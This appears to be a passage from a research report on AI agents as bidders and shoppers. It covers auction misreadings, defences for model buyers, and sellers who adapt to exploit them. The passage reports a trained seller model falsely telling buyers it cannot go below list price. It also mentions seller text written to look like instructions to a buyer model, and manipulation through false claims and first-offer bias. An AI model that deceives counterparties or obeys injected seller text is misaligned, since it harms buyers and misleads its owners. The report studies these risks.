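| Removing the seller's prose | Not in auctions | False facts, position and timing |
| Stronger model | Yes, with mixed results | Consistent misreadings, haste |

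Keeping the rule text fixed takes little effort and prevents the auctioneer from experimenting with the wording. An owner can also replace the auctioneer's description with one that has worked well for their model, such as the one that describes winning and losing as two paths. However, the owner needs to test the fixed text again whenever the model changes.

If the auctioneer agrees to switch to an ascending clock, overbidding becomes hard, since the model only has to leave once the price passes its value. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, no model, including the stronger ones, stayed materially past that point. Gemma, which had bid $5.27 below its value on average in sealed-bid auctions, came within about 30 cents of its value with the clock. Claude Sonnet 5's average error still depended on the prompt. It was $0.49 when the prompt described the bidders' values as private and independent, and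 $2.12 when it used a description written for auctions in which values are related.

In a second-price auction with a stated value, a short program can bid that value without a model having to read the rules. A program can also sort schools by a student's stated preferences. But if a model first has to identify the auction format for the program, the misreading behind Sonnet 5's bad bids could recur and lead the program to bid two-thirds of the value, so the owner should specify the format in advance.

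Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, tested how well code protects a buyer when sellers can respond to it. Two sellers offered subscriptions with allowances, credits and extra charges. Each seller chose a markup and one of three descriptions of the same fees. The more complicated descriptions reordered the clauses or gave amounts that needed converting. The buyer was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the calculator version, the model turned each contract into a formula, and a program calculated the totals and picked the better offer. In the disclosure version, the model received verified totals and chose between the offers itself.

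The calculator found the best option 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for disclosure, and left consumers better off when every combination of prices and descriptions was equally common. Ning then worked out which combinations were stable, meaning that neither seller could profit by changing its own choice. In the worst stable outcome for consumers, their surplus was 33 with the calculator and 53 with disclosure, in the simulation's currency.

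An accurate buyer can do worse because some errors are much more profitable for sellers than others. The model could still leave a charge out of its formula or apply a credit wrongly, and sellers gain most from such mistakes on expensive contracts. The reversal is uncertain, because the advantage of disclosure ranged from −13 to 34 when Ning recalculated the sellers' choices on resampled contracts. The experiment is still a good reason to test a defence against sellers who adapt to it, rather than on a fixed set of offers. A buyer that always calculated the totals correctly would give sellers no reason to use complicated descriptions.

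Combining a model's bids across paraphrases of a prompt should help when the model occasionally misreads a particular wording. If it misreads one paraphrase in five, and the misreadings are independent, the median of five bids is wrong about 6 percent of the time. The median is better than the mean here because a single mistaken bid of 20 among four bids of 30 lowers the mean to 28 but leaves the median at 30. Neither corrects a habit such as shading every bid, which would affect all five. Paraphrasing a seller's message would also preserve its claims, so every version would still include a boast about 10,000 customers.

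The owner's system could remove the seller's prose, including those claims, and pass on only the price, specifications and return policy. It could also shuffle the products to reduce the effect of position. Removing the prose loses some useful information, and the model that extracts the facts still has to read the seller's text, including any passage written to look like instructions. Converting the text to structured data isn't enough if the sales claims stay in, because the model Jev reacted more strongly to a sales claim in that form.

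Warnings are easier to add but less reliable. In the haggling experiments, warned buyers mostly still paid more than when the seller was not told to anchor. *Framing Matters* (2026) concludes from earlier research that instructions, step-by-step reasoning and direct adjustments to a model's internal activity protect only partly against framing, or work only in some settings.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they resist some kinds of influence better than others. In the marketplace that Bansal and colleagues built, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all the false claims, yet in some conditions it always accepted the first proposal it received. A seller could profit from this by responding faster, without changing its description.

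### Whether the gains would last

Competition may reduce the profit from exploiting models without protecting their owners. If one seller gains from calling its product a best-seller, others will copy the phrase, and the price premium it earned will shrink. But the phrase could still raise all sellers' prices if it made buyers less sensitive to price. Owners could leave an auction site that misleads their models, but only if they notice. Their models' reports may not alert them, since the GPT-4o buyers who paid more under anchoring were slightly more satisfied with their deals.

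Competition doesn't always correct such problems. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 that firms in a competitive market can keep hiding add-on prices when some human consumers don't think about them. In Affonso's simulation, increasing the number of sellers from six to 36 reduced consumers' losses from 37 percent to 20 percent. When people overrode half of the AI buyer's choices, consumers still lost 15 percent.

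The other side can also train its model. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller against three copies of a buyer that had already learned to bargain hard in their earlier project. At the start of training, the seller sometimes offered to sell below cost, and its deals captured only about 7 percent of the gap between its cost and the list price. By the end, they captured about 68 percent. In one negotiation, the seller told buyers that it couldn't go below the list price of $34.99, although its cost was $18.75.

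The result of that experiment suggests that an owner can't train a negotiator once and expect the advantage to last. It doesn't show which side would win if both kept training, because the buyers couldn't adapt and one of the three could always afford the full list price.

Model updates may erase an exploiter's gains too, since wording tuned to one model can fail on the next. But an exploiter who learns by trial and error can start again after each update. In Affonso's simulation, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together became substantial within 3,500 rounds on average. A large online shop makes that many sales in well under a day. An update can also introduce a new misreading, which will shift many bids at once if many bidders use the same model.
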